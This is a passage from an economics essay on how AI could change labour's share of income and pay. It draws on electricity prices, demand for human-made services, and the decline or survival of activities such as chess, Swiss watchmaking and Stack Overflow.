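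Engines displaced horses by lowering the value of their work rather than by outbidding them for land. In Barnett's scenario, food becomes expensive because AI systems compete for the land, but horse feed became cheaper, because tractors ran on fuel and left more hay for the remaining horses. Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses*, explains that engines made food and transport so abundant that their prices dropped, while a horse could still do no more in a day than before. Eventually a horse's earnings no longer covered its upkeep.

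Upkeep took a lot of human work. Farmers spent 792 million hours looking after horses in 1944, according to an official estimate that Olmstead and Rhode cite. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, puts the number of animals that year at 12.6 million, so each needed about 63 hours of care. A horse needs this care whether or not it works, and tractors left horses with less and less to do. By 1956, two-thirds of the farms that still used horses or mules worked them fewer than ten days a year. Csorba also cites a 1943 study in the South, where replacing mules with a tractor cut the operating cost per acre by up to half for some tasks.

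Tabarrok argues that people are unlikely to share this fate. He thinks engines were better than horses by about the same factor at everything, so horses had nothing to specialise in, whereas AI is much further ahead of people at some tasks than at others. The history of the tractor doesn't quite support this, because horses were relatively good at some tasks. Early tractors were huge and could not weed between rows of growing crops, and 18.6% of farms still kept both tractors and animals in 1940. A 1915 tractor sales booklet, quoted in *Learning more from horse employment history*, told farmers they would always need some horses for light jobs. But manufacturers kept improving the tractor, with a general-purpose model in 1924 and rubber tyres in the 1930s, until it could do those tasks too. Specialisation seems to have delayed the horses' replacement by a few decades.

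His other two arguments are stronger. People, unlike horses, can use new technology to produce more. People also own the AI systems, and may spend the proceeds on things that other people make. Horses owned nothing and had no vote, so they could not demand a share of what tractors produced or stop farmers from turning their pasture over to cattle. Their owners decided whether to breed, keep or sell them. In 1940, 6% of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. By 1956 the share was 49%, and most of those animals were slaughtered for dog and cat food.

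In 1966, the economist Wassily Leontief was already using the example of horses to warn about the future of human workers. American unemployment passed 10% in 1982, which made him look prescient, but the rate has generally been far lower since. The machines of that period replaced people at particular tasks, as railways had replaced horses on long journeys. His warning has not yet been properly tested, because nothing has replaced human work in general the way the tractor replaced farm horses.

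### Electricity bills

Households and AI companies already compete for electricity. Data centres used 1.9% of American electricity in 2018 and 4.4% in 2023, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, 2026), a review partly funded by Google's philanthropic arm. Forecasts for 2028 range from 6.7% to 12%. Household electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, then rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. Consumer Reports cites a federal analysis that found a 7.3% rise between April 2025 and April 2026.

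The timing of the rise in electricity prices fits the theory that AI is outbidding households, but the rise has many other possible causes. In California, which has had some of the largest increases, wildfire costs make up about 17% of what utilities need to collect from customers. Elsewhere, utilities are repairing storm damage and replacing old equipment. Rhodium Group also cites gas exports, armed conflicts and the rising cost of wind and solar power.

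Until recently, data centres may have made electricity cheaper. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill*, estimate that doubling a state's data-centre capacity lowered household electricity prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024. They work at EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry. Simply comparing states could be misleading, because companies might choose states where power is already cheap. The researchers therefore used the 1947 plan for American motorways, which helps predict where data centres went because fibre-optic cables follow the motorways and data centres follow the cables. This method works only if the plan has no other effect on today's prices after accounting for population and economic activity, an assumption that is reasonable but hard to prove.

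Extra demand can lower household electricity prices by spreading the grid's fixed costs over more sales. If a grid has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells 1,000 gigawatt-hours, it must charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. If a data centre buys another 200 gigawatt-hours and the grid has spare capacity, 8.3 cents is enough. But if the grid has no spare capacity and new supply costs more than existing supply, extra demand can raise prices. Watten and colleagues warn that this could happen, given the shortages of turbines and transformers and the much larger data centres that companies are now building.

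Data centres may already have raised the price people pay for electricity in the area served by PJM, which runs the grid in 13 states from Virginia to Illinois. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) reports that research at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory singled out PJM as an exception to its findings elsewhere. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power stations to be available in a future year. The price per megawatt-day rose from $29 for 2024 to $329 for 2026 and $334 for 2027. Without a temporary cap, it would have reached nearly $530. One auction left the grid 6.6 gigawatts short of its target for reserves, mainly because forecast demand had risen by 5.2 gigawatts, almost all of it from data centres. When supply can hardly respond, a fairly small increase in demand can raise the price everyone pays many times over.

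PJM's independent market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from four auctions to data centres (Howland, 2026, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*). These auctions are only part of the cost of electricity. Total wholesale costs rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 covered by *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026). Data centre load accounted for 9% of that total, or about $5 billion, while the increase was about $18 billion, so even on the monitor's figures much of the increase probably has other causes.

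Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put much of the blame on PJM itself. They say bills in the region have risen about 20%, and estimate that errors in PJM's model of supply and demand will have cost its customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells a rival model. The two explanations are partly compatible, since a badly designed auction could make prices rise more for the same growth in demand.

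The estimated effect on a typical household is still modest. *Don't Blame the Data Centers*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, summarises a University of Southern California study that linked a new data centre to wholesale prices that were $3.44 per megawatt-hour higher across the surrounding price zone. If suppliers passed on the full increase, a household using 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $3 more. ConsumerAffairs reports a projection that the average bill could rise by about 8% by 2030, or $12 a month on a bill of $150, and by more than 25% in parts of Virginia. Most households can absorb $12 a month, but about 24% of American households could not pay an electricity bill in full at some point in 2024. For them, even a small increase may mean going without heating or cooling.

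Unlike horses, these households can vote and complain to regulators. In August 2026, PJM proposed that new users of 50 megawatts or more should lose power first in an emergency, starting in June 2027, unless they bring their own supply. The plan would also stop counting users who bring no supply towards demand in the auctions (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). In November, consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*). New York has gone further and temporarily banned the largest new data centres. Regulators can therefore prevent electricity from simply going to whoever can pay most for it, as land does in the Cobb-Douglas model.

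### Memory chips

Computer memory is a scarce input, but factories can eventually make more of it. AI processors need a fast kind called high-bandwidth memory, and the same few manufacturers also make the ordinary memory in phones and laptops. A new factory takes years to build, and in the meantime, production capacity that goes to AI is unavailable for consumer devices. Ordinary memory became much more expensive in late 2025, partly because AI companies bought more and partly because manufacturers had cut production during an earlier slump in prices. High prices encourage manufacturers to build new factories, so a shortage of memory should be easier to end than a shortage of land.

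## Demand for work because a person does it

A good or service is human-intrinsic if customers value it partly because a person provides it, as with a concert, a sermon or a football match. Human company and human performance would stay scarce even if AI systems made most other things plentiful, because factories cannot increase the supply of people as they eventually can with memory chips. If people want enough human-intrinsic goods, some human work could keep its value once machines can do everything else.

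### Imas's relational sector

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?* (2026), expects spending and jobs to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where the human element is part of what the customer pays for. He includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and the clergy as well as arts and crafts. His opening example is Starbucks, which tried running its cafes with fewer workers and more automation. Although machines can easily make coffee, the company decided the change was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per store.

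Imas builds on a point that Thompson and his co-authors raised against Restrepo, that richer people spend a larger share of their income on things like education. Automation would make people richer by making ordinary goods cheap. Imas cites Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who estimate that rising incomes account for over 75% of past shifts in spending between agriculture, manufacturing and services. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, but the ratio was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education.

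Imas also thinks demand for relational goods is hard to satisfy, since people want things partly because others want them and can't have them. In experiments he ran with Kristof Madarasz, people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a random group of others couldn't get it.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas uses a doctor as an example. Software could take over the insurance forms and the calls to pharmaceutical companies, and patients might still pay more for a person to deliver the diagnosis and offer support. That would be enough to keep the job in the relational sector. By Imas's count, the sectors he has in mind employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

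That figure shows how many people work in these sectors, but not how many their customers would still want if machines could do the job equally well. Imas told Patel that nobody has collected the data needed to tell the two apart. Imas also accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and argues only that it will remain substantial.

### How labour's share could approach 100%

Trammell's essay for Forethought contains a more extreme possibility, in which labour ends up with nearly all income. Suppose that everyone's satisfaction, u, depends on the machine-made goods (K) and human services (L) that they consume:

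u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

This formula gives human services little importance. Machine-made goods alone can bring satisfaction close to 10, while human services can add at most 1.

One more unit of machine-made goods adds 10e^(−K) to satisfaction, and one more unit of human services adds e^(−L). In a competitive market, prices are proportional to these amounts, because otherwise people could gain by buying more of one and less of the other. Suppose machine-made goods multiply while each person still consumes 1 unit of human services, because the number of workers per person cannot grow.

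| Machine-made goods per person | Price of one unit of human services, in machine-made goods | Labour's share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 12% |
| 5 | 5.5 | 52% |
| 10 | 810 | 99% |

When the quantity of machine-made goods doubles from 5 to 10, their price relative to human services falls by a factor of about 148. Total spending on them therefore falls by a factor of about 74, even though people have twice as many. By then people have so much that another doubling would hardly please them, but they value a concert ticket as much as ever. Spending on machine-made goods also eventually falls under any other formula that limits how much satisfaction they can give.

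Human services are also a luxury in this example. If the average person has 5 units of machine-made goods and 1 of human services, someone with less than about 38% of the average budget buys no human services, while an extremely rich person spends about five-sixths of their budget on them.

Machines might one day build more machines without human help while people still pay to hear other people sing. Trammell thinks standard models of automation tend to overlook this possibility because they treat consumer goods and the machines that make them as a single kind of output.

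### Why the share would probably fall anyway

Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to approach zero in the long run. One of his reasons is that many things besides human services would stay scarce, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts, uncongested roads and patented products. Any of them could absorb the money people no longer spend on ordinary goods. At present, arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of American GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

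A lot of spending could also go to contests. If a company's sales depend on its share of all advertising, then doubling everyone's advertising leaves sales unchanged, and each company has as much reason as before to buy 10% more. Companies could keep spending the same fraction of their income on advertising, however cheap it became. For armies, the fraction could even rise if the side with the largest force were almost certain to win. For lawsuits, it could fall, because beyond some point more legal work probably wouldn't change the verdict. In Trammell's central case, contests keep a constant share of spending, which would stop labour's share from reaching 100% but would not push it to zero.

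Some people might also never run out of uses for machine-made goods. A philanthropist who wanted to create as many happy artificial minds as possible would value the billionth mind as much as the first. If such people saved and invested more than everyone else, their spending could eventually dominate the economy.

A further problem is that enjoying human services takes time. Trammell changes his formula so that L is the fraction of a person's time spent on human services and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives:

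u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

An hour with a human performer is always worth 1 here, and an hour with the alternatives is worth N(1 − e^(−K)). Once the alternatives are worth more than 1, people spend no time on human services, even free ones. Trammell compares this to horses, which most people would not go back to riding for transport even for free. The formula relies on a rather strong assumption that nobody ever tires of machine-made entertainment or wants a change. The argument also seems weaker for services such as childcare, which free up the buyer's time.

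Trammell's final argument is that people keep inventing new things to buy. Coca-Cola's original drink made up over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up under 20% today, although Americans now drink far more soda per person. Its share fell because competitors developed hundreds of other drinks. If the only other soda had been 7Up, people would soon have had enough of it, and Coke's share of spending would have risen. The company was in a stronger position than human workers would be, because it could limit the supply of Coke to the most profitable quantity.

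He applies the same reasoning to Mongolia in the year 1000. An economist there might have predicted that people would eventually have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted, and would spend nearly everything on songs, which would still take as much work as ever. A thousand years later, Mongolians spend almost nothing on songs. They started buying cars and smartphones, which no number of horses can replace.

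Imas told Patel that performers are the wrong comparison, because the relational sector is much broader. Teachers and nurses receive a much larger share of spending than they did in the year 1000. But no machine could teach or nurse during that time, so that growth does not show how much customers care whether a person does the work. As Trammell says, labour has resisted substitution for so long mainly because human minds and hands could do things that nothing else could. Chess is one of the few cases where machines are clearly better and people still pay more in total to watch humans than to watch machines.

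Imas also points out that today's billionaires, who can already afford any machine-made product, spend heavily on handmade clothes, original art and hand-prepared food. In the discussion below Imas's essay, Trammell replies that the rich have probably spent more on such things than the poor since the Dark Ages. Society has become hundreds of times richer since then, yet human performers still receive a share close to zero. This is a good objection because billionaires can buy only what already exists, which makes their spending weak evidence of what people will want after many more inventions.

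### Hubmer's study of American spending

*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer, 2023) measures two of these forces in the United States to explain why labour's share of income held roughly steady until about 1980 and then fell.

In the 2018 version of his paper, Hubmer calculated the labour share of 362 goods and services in six years between 1982 and 2007, counting wages along the whole supply chain. The labour share of a loaf of bread, for example, includes the pay of the miller as well as the baker. He then matched these figures to the spending of 91,894 households. The goods bought by a household at the 90th percentile of income had a labour share 6 to 8 percentage points higher than those bought by a household at the 10th percentile.

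The pattern is clear in Hubmer's sector figures, in the supplement to the published paper. The middle column below shows how much more a household spends on each category when its total spending is 1% higher.

| Category | Extra spending | Labour share |
|---|---|---|
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 2.0% | 66% |
| Construction | 1.7% | 75% |
| Education | 1.4% | 79% |
| Health care and social assistance | 1.3% | 75% |
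| Housing | 0.5% | 17% |

Economic growth should therefore raise labour's share, since richer people buy more of what takes a lot of labour to produce. But equipment became cheaper over the same period, with its price falling by 6.3% a year relative to consumer goods between 1982 and 2007. Firms replaced so many workers with machines that labour's share fell, and it fell most for goods that take a lot of equipment to make. Before about 1980, the two effects roughly cancelled out.

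Between 1982 and 2012, labour's share of consumer spending fell by 5.5 percentage points. Changes in what people bought raised it by 3.0 points, while changes in how firms produced each good lowered it by 8.5 points.

Imas and Trammell both cite this result, but Imas emphasises that demand did shift towards labour-intensive goods, while Trammell emphasises that technology had the larger effect. Trammell also suspects that much of the 8.5 points came from new products that took less labour than the ones they replaced. Hubmer's model assumes a fixed list of goods, so it can't confirm this.

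The study supports Imas less than it might seem to, because a good can be labour-intensive even if buyers don't care whether a person makes it. Construction has a high labour share and rich households spend a lot on it, but few of them would mind if robots did the building. If AI systems could do this work, rich households' preference for labour-intensive goods might largely disappear.

### What people pay when the maker is human

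Experiments can test the preference for human work more directly, by changing only what buyers know about who made a product. By contrast, respondents to the survey in *Struggle Premium* (2026) were only asked what they would do and did not have to pay anything. In that survey, 72.9% said they would pay more for creative work by a human than for similar work by AI.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story and told some that a human had written it and others that an AI system had. Readers who thought an AI system wrote it rated it lower. But they spent as long reading it as readers who thought a human wrote it, and were willing to pay and work as much to finish it.

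Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a small market for computer games, with 1,025 participants across three studies. Amateurs and 180 people who work in creative industries designed simple games by instructing an AI coding agent, testing the result and revising it over three rounds. For other games, an AI system wrote a single instruction to the same agent, without human help and with no chance to test the game. Buyers then stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a new game for at least a minute instead of the plain version it started from. They bought the game only if a randomly drawn price was below their stated amount, so they had no reason to misstate what it was worth to them.

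In the first study, buyers would pay an average of 47 cents for a game designed by AI alone and 37 cents for one designed by an amateur. In a later study, buyers also valued professionals' games less than AI games, by 0.16 standard deviations. Telling buyers who had designed the games made no clear difference. Across the studies, they valued the AI games 6.8 cents more than the human games when they did not know the designer and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer did not help the human games either.

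The human designers had not expected this. Before seeing what the AI system could do, the amateurs predicted that their own games would sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and the professionals predicted 17 cents more.

This is good evidence that a "human-made" label won't protect ordinary creative work from a better or cheaper competitor. It is weaker evidence that people have no preference for human work at all, because the human designers had also used AI, and the labels mentioned this. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people rated art with an AI label lower even when the AI had only assisted a human artist. Buyers might therefore have paid extra for a game that a person had programmed without AI. Playing a stranger's game for a minute is also very different from attending a concert or being cared for through a long illness. Conlon and Schwardmann are unsure whether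 their results extend to markets with superstars, such as music and books, or to cases where the buyer knows the maker.

Imas has also found a premium for human work in physical art prints. He and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for prints, and found that being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but of an AI-made print by only 21% (Imas). He told Patel that bidders paid real money, that the alternative to a single copy was an edition of 500, and that people valued a unique human-made print much more than a unique AI-made one. He also told him that the number of copies made "no difference" for AI prints, which does not match the 21% in his essay. Either way, people seem to feel that an AI system could always produce another copy.

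Uniqueness may explain the difference between the two results. Anyone can copy a computer game, so its buyer gets no special connection to the designer, whereas the owner of a single print does. If so, the premium might extend to tailoring and therapy, which are different for each customer, but not to most writing, design or software. Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on nursing or teaching, which matter far more for employment than art prints do.

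### What a falling share would mean for performers' pay

Even if Trammell is right about the share, people who provide human-intrinsic services could still become much richer. Whether they do depends on who their customers are. In the conversation with Imas and Trammell, Patel points out that people would spend part of their income on machine-made goods, while the machine economy would have no reason to hire human baristas. Money would therefore keep flowing out of the human economy, and something would have to bring it back in.

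Suppose that people can earn wages only by serving one another, and that all their other income comes from owning machines or from government payments. If they spend a fraction s of their total income on human services, then:

wages = s × (wages + other income)

which rearranges to:

wages = s / (1 − s) × other income

If s, the share of income that people spend on each other, is 20% and other income is 100, wages are 25. If s then falls to 2% while other income grows to 10,000, wages rise to 204, about eight times as high. There could be more concerts than before, with better-paid musicians.

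If people have no other income, however, wages are zero for any value of s below 100%. People can't all pay for machine-made food by selling services to each other. In this example, a taste for human services can spread the income from machines among more people, but it cannot replace that income. People could avoid zero wages only if they still had something to sell to the machine economy, such as ordinary work at whatever wage it then paid, or if the law reserved certain jobs for them, as in Korinek and Suh's simulations.

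The total is also a poor guide to what a typical worker would earn. If total wages in the relational sector rose eightfold but the number of workers there rose tenfold as people lost other jobs, average pay would fall by a fifth. Pay would also have to keep up with the price of land and other things AI systems might bid for.

Some human services would spread income much more widely than others. A carer can look after only a few people at once, so more demand for care means more jobs for carers, but one famous singer can fill a stadium and sell recordings to millions. Trammell thinks labour's share might stay above zero only because of a few top entertainers, while everyone else's wages dwindle as a fraction of GDP. Imas's explanation of why people value human work makes this more likely in some markets, because customers who want what others cannot have will compete for the most sought-after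 artists rather than hire unknown ones.

People who lose this kind of work would lose more than their pay. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, about 81% of designers were at least moderately proud of their games, and 92% were willing to pay something to design one rather than skip the task, though partly because they expected to earn money from it. Some would presumably keep designing games as a hobby if they had another income, but GDP would not measure the loss to those who stopped.

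## Minimum scale: when a shrinking activity can no longer support itself

An activity can disappear while people still want it. A theatre with fifty loyal customers a night has to close if fifty tickets don't pay for the building and the actors. Economists call costs that stay about the same however much a business sells fixed costs. An activity that has to pay its own way survives only if its revenue covers them:

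share × total market ≥ fixed costs

If each sale also uses up materials or labour, only what is left after paying for those counts towards the fixed costs.

Suppose people in a city spend $100 million a year on entertainment, and 3% of that goes to the only theatre. The theatre costs $2 million a year to run, whether the seats are full or empty. Thirty years later, AI has made the city richer and provided many other ways to spend an evening. The entertainment market has quadrupled after inflation, and the theatre's share has fallen to 1%.

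| | At the start | Thirty years later, same costs | Thirty years later, tripled costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total market | $100m | $400m | $400m |
| Theatre's share | 3% | 1% | 1% |
| Revenue | $3m | $4m | $4m |
| Fixed costs | $2m | $2m | $6m |
| Surplus | $1m | $2m | −$2m |

The theatre's revenue rises by a third either way. If its costs triple, however, it closes despite taking in more money than it did at the start, because that money buys less than half as much of what a theatre needs.

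### Why the floor can rise

In the 1960s, the economists William Baumol and William Bowen explained why costs like these tend to rise, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet still needs four players and takes as long to perform as it did two centuries ago. Factory workers now produce far more per hour, and their pay has risen accordingly. Musicians' pay had to rise too, or many would have taken other jobs. Concerts therefore became more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

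An activity can survive the disease, because the growth that raises wages also makes customers richer. The smallest share on which an activity can survive is its fixed costs divided by the total market. In the example, this minimum fell from 2% to 1.5% even though costs tripled, because the market grew faster. If costs grow as fast as the market, the minimum share never falls, and an activity whose share keeps shrinking towards zero will eventually close.

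AI could also reverse some of the rise in costs. Actors' pay rises only because they could earn more elsewhere, so if wages collapse as in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, actors will cost less to hire. People with enough income from other sources might even act for free. Rent and heating would still be a problem if AI firms bid up the price of land and energy, so choirs would probably find it easier to keep going than ice rinks, which need more of both.

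A growing activity can also face rising costs. US Chess's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) warns that inflation and higher costs are making national tournaments harder to run without more revenue, even though the federation's membership is growing.

### Suppliers and other participants

An activity also depends on suppliers that have fixed costs of their own. Suppose ten theatres share a workshop that builds their sets and costs $1 million a year to run, so each theatre pays $100,000. If four close, the other six have to pay about $167,000 each. Any theatre that can't find the extra $67,000 closes too, which raises the bill again for the rest. The whole group can collapse within a few years, even if audiences have been shrinking slowly for decades.

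Some activities depend more on other participants than on money. A chess club is no use to a member who can't find an opponent. Each person who leaves makes the activity slightly less attractive to everyone else, so some departures can lead to more.

### Training the next generation

A skill also needs a steady supply of learners, who may stop coming long before customers do. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as anticipatory disinvestment, in which people and firms invest less in developing human abilities that they expect AI to replace, and more in AI. This makes the replacement more likely.

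Suppose learning a trade costs $150,000 in fees and lost earnings, and raises a person's pay by $15,000 a year. Ignoring interest, the training pays for itself after ten years. Someone who expects AI to take over the trade seven years after she qualifies will not learn it. If AI actually takes twenty years, her decision was a mistake, but the trade still has one fewer worker.

In an ordinary labour market, a shortage of skilled people would partly correct itself by raising their pay, which would attract learners. But higher pay also gives firms more reason to automate the work, as Trammell and Korinek's argument about robots implies, and potential learners may realise this.

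Kulveit and colleagues do not measure how common anticipatory disinvestment is. It would be easy to miss, because people who already have the skill can keep working for decades, and the trade might look healthy until they retire.

### Chess after Deep Blue

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In January of that year, 22,742 players had a rating from FIDE, the international chess federation, according to the historical archive OlimpBase. By about May 2025, FIDE's standard list had 502,209 players (ChessBase's *Chess Statistics Today* (2025)).

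Part of this 22-fold increase comes from a rule change. FIDE used to list only players rated 2000 or above, but by 2012 it had lowered the minimum to 1000 (*FIDE Statistics Suggest That Chess Is On The Rise*, 2012). Many of the additional players would have been too weak for the old list.

The online figures leave little doubt that chess has grown, though. *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026) reports that the largest chess site had 100 million members in December 2022 and 250 million a little over three years later. Some of those accounts must be inactive, but people played 23 million games against each other on the site on 17 February 2026 (*State of Chess* (2026)). The company earns more than $100 million a year, according to Sherwood News, so it can easily afford its servers.

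People play much more chess than before, even though they no longer play the best chess in the world. Chess can also survive at a very small scale, because a game needs only two people and a cheap board or two phones. The internet has made it easy to find an opponent at any hour.

### Swiss watches after quartz

Swiss watchmaking did suffer an absolute decline. Quartz watches, which keep time with a vibrating crystal and a battery, went on sale in 1969 and soon became cheaper and more accurate than mechanical ones. Between 1970 and the mid-1980s, employment in the Swiss industry fell from about 90,000 to just over 30,000, and the number of companies fell from about 1,600 to 600.

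Mechanical watches survived as luxuries. They now make up roughly a third of the watches Switzerland exports but more than four-fifths of the value of those exports. Fewer expensive watches can cover the same fixed costs as many cheap ones. A workshop with $500,000 of fixed costs can cover them by selling 10,000 watches that each bring in $50 more than their materials cost, or 500 watches that each bring in $1,000 more.

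Employment has since recovered to over 60,000, though this includes people who make quartz watches. From 1983, the inexpensive quartz Swatch brought the industry badly needed sales while demand for mechanical watches was still weak. The surviving watchmakers still depend on shared suppliers. A single company, Nivarox, makes most of the hairsprings that regulate Swiss mechanical watches, so many brands would be in trouble if it closed.

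### Stack Overflow since ChatGPT

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers post questions for other programmers to answer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these counts from the site's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (release of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
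| June 2026 | 1,705 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts leave out deleted questions and change slightly depending on when someone runs the query. For July 2026, PPC Land (2026) found 1,442 questions and Cornelißen later found 1,175. By either count, the number has fallen by about 99% since ChatGPT came out. Programmers probably ask more questions than ever if we include those they ask AI systems, so Stack Overflow's share of questions has fallen even further than the number it receives.

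The number of questions had nearly halved between the peak and the release of ChatGPT, so AI did not start the decline. Many users blame unfriendly moderation. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, of which 49% were closed, ignored or voted down without explanation. But complaints about moderation go back years, and the site still received 1.3 million questions in 2022.

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites to isolate the effect of ChatGPT. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, who had difficulty accessing ChatGPT, and two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to these sites. The true effect was probably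 larger, because ChatGPT must have drawn some people away from the comparison sites too.

Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, compared activity in the months around ChatGPT's release with the same months a year earlier. Questions on Stack Overflow fell markedly, but posts in Reddit's programming communities did not. Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger social bonds on Reddit, where people come partly to socialize. This explanation is plausible, but their data end in March 2023, and the two sites differ in other ways.

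Both studies cover only the first few months, so they show that ChatGPT caused a substantial early drop, but not how much of the later collapse came from better AI and how much from people leaving because others had left. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible cycle in which, as users leave, contributors get less help and social contact in return for their answers and lose interest in writing them. In the first year after ChatGPT's release, established answerers wrote less, while people who had mostly asked questions began to post more answers. These answers increasingly resembled ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

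The questions people still ask are harder. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify 54,600 questions by difficulty. Over the three years after ChatGPT's release, basic questions fell from about a third of the total to 7%, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%.

If those percentages apply to the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell by 86%, from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200, even though their share more than tripled. Research by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, reported by Knowledge at Wharton, did find a little growth early on, with about 1,700 more questions a month that combined topics in new ways, but it also found about 10,700 fewer on existing topics.

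Basic questions matter because they are how people join. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes research at Beijing Normal University on seven sites in the Stack Exchange network, to which Stack Overflow belongs. Where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by nearly half, while the regulars hardly changed. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports almost the opposite. Kenny Ching at the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors for 17 months and found that the most reputable were leaving increasingly fast. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found similar declines at every level of experience.

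These findings may differ because the researchers studied different sites and periods. Losing either group would damage a site, because newcomers depend on experts for good answers and eventually replace the experts who leave.

The company has fared better than the community. In a reply quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), it points out that it has moved into products for businesses and that AI developers use its archive, which PPC Land puts at roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Stack Overflow can therefore survive as a business and a reference library even if hardly anyone posts there.

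Chess organisers ban computer help during games, which works because players and spectators want a contest between people. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated posts soon after ChatGPT's release, but the ban could not save the site, because most people who asked questions there wanted an answer and did not mind where it came from. Watch buyers who only wanted to know the time bought quartz, but enough others were willing to pay a high price for mechanical watches to keep their makers in business.

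### Firms that keep people in charge

Human-run firms face the same condition when they compete with firms that leave more decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind, because AI systems will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supplies and prices. AI systems are also easier to multiply, since copying one takes only more compute, while a human expert takes years to train.

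Suppose a firm with $5 million in sales spends $500,000 a year more on managers than an otherwise identical rival run by AI. To earn the same profit, it has to charge 10% more and still keep its customers. If it loses half its sales but still needs all its managers, it has to charge 20% more, which will probably drive away more customers. Its owners could accept a lower profit instead, but they might then find it hard to raise money from investors.

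Small firms have traditionally survived in markets too small to interest a large competitor. If it costs $1 million to enter a market that would yield a profit of $50,000 a year, large competitors stay out. This protection may not last, because an AI-run company that can copy its staff might enter the same market for $20,000.

A niche is safer if the rival cannot sell the same thing at any price. This is the case when customers are paying for a person's involvement, or when the law requires a person to do the work or take responsibility for it. Even then, the firm has to earn enough from the niche to cover its costs. A law that requires a human signature does little to protect human-run firms if an AI-run rival can hire one person to sign everything.

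Governments could narrow the cost gap. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers face minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, while few comparable rules or taxes apply to AI systems. Some human-run firms might therefore lose to rivals that are no more efficient but pay less tax. Changing the tax rules would help these firms, but not those far less productive than their rivals.

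### What can come back

A closure is terminal only if nobody can reverse it. US Chess (2023) reports that its membership fell from 97,000 to 52,000 during the pandemic, the lowest since 1983, then recovered to 100,179 by February 2023. Former members still knew how to play, and clubs needed little more than a room to start again.

Skills that depend on special equipment are harder to recover. In 1975, the American owners of the Swiss watchmaker Zenith ordered it to stop making mechanical movements. Charles Vermot, an employee, hid the tools and plans for one, the El Primero, in an attic. Zenith used them to resume production in the 1980s, when people who knew how to make the movement were still available.

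Records and money may not be enough without such people. The United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in nuclear warheads, in 1989. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and almost everyone who had worked on it had left. Restarting production ran at least a year late and about $70 million over budget. The new material did not work properly at first because modern methods removed an impurity. The original makers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete records of what they knew would have left that out.

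AI might make such losses rarer by storing far more detailed records and teaching from them. An AI tutor could presumably help someone revive a board game or a programming language that nobody had used for fifty years. It would be less help with a craft whose last practitioners never described or filmed their technique.

Communities are hard to revive for a different reason. Stack Overflow's archive is intact and many of its former contributors are still programmers, but each has little incentive to return until the others do.

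Keeping a few people practising usually costs less than starting again from nothing. The theatre whose costs tripled needs a subsidy of $2 million a year to stay open, which is 0.5% of what its city spends on entertainment. A subsidy like this becomes easier to afford as the economy grows, if the people who care about the theatre still have the money to pay for it or the political influence to get it funded.

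## What labour-share and wage figures show so far

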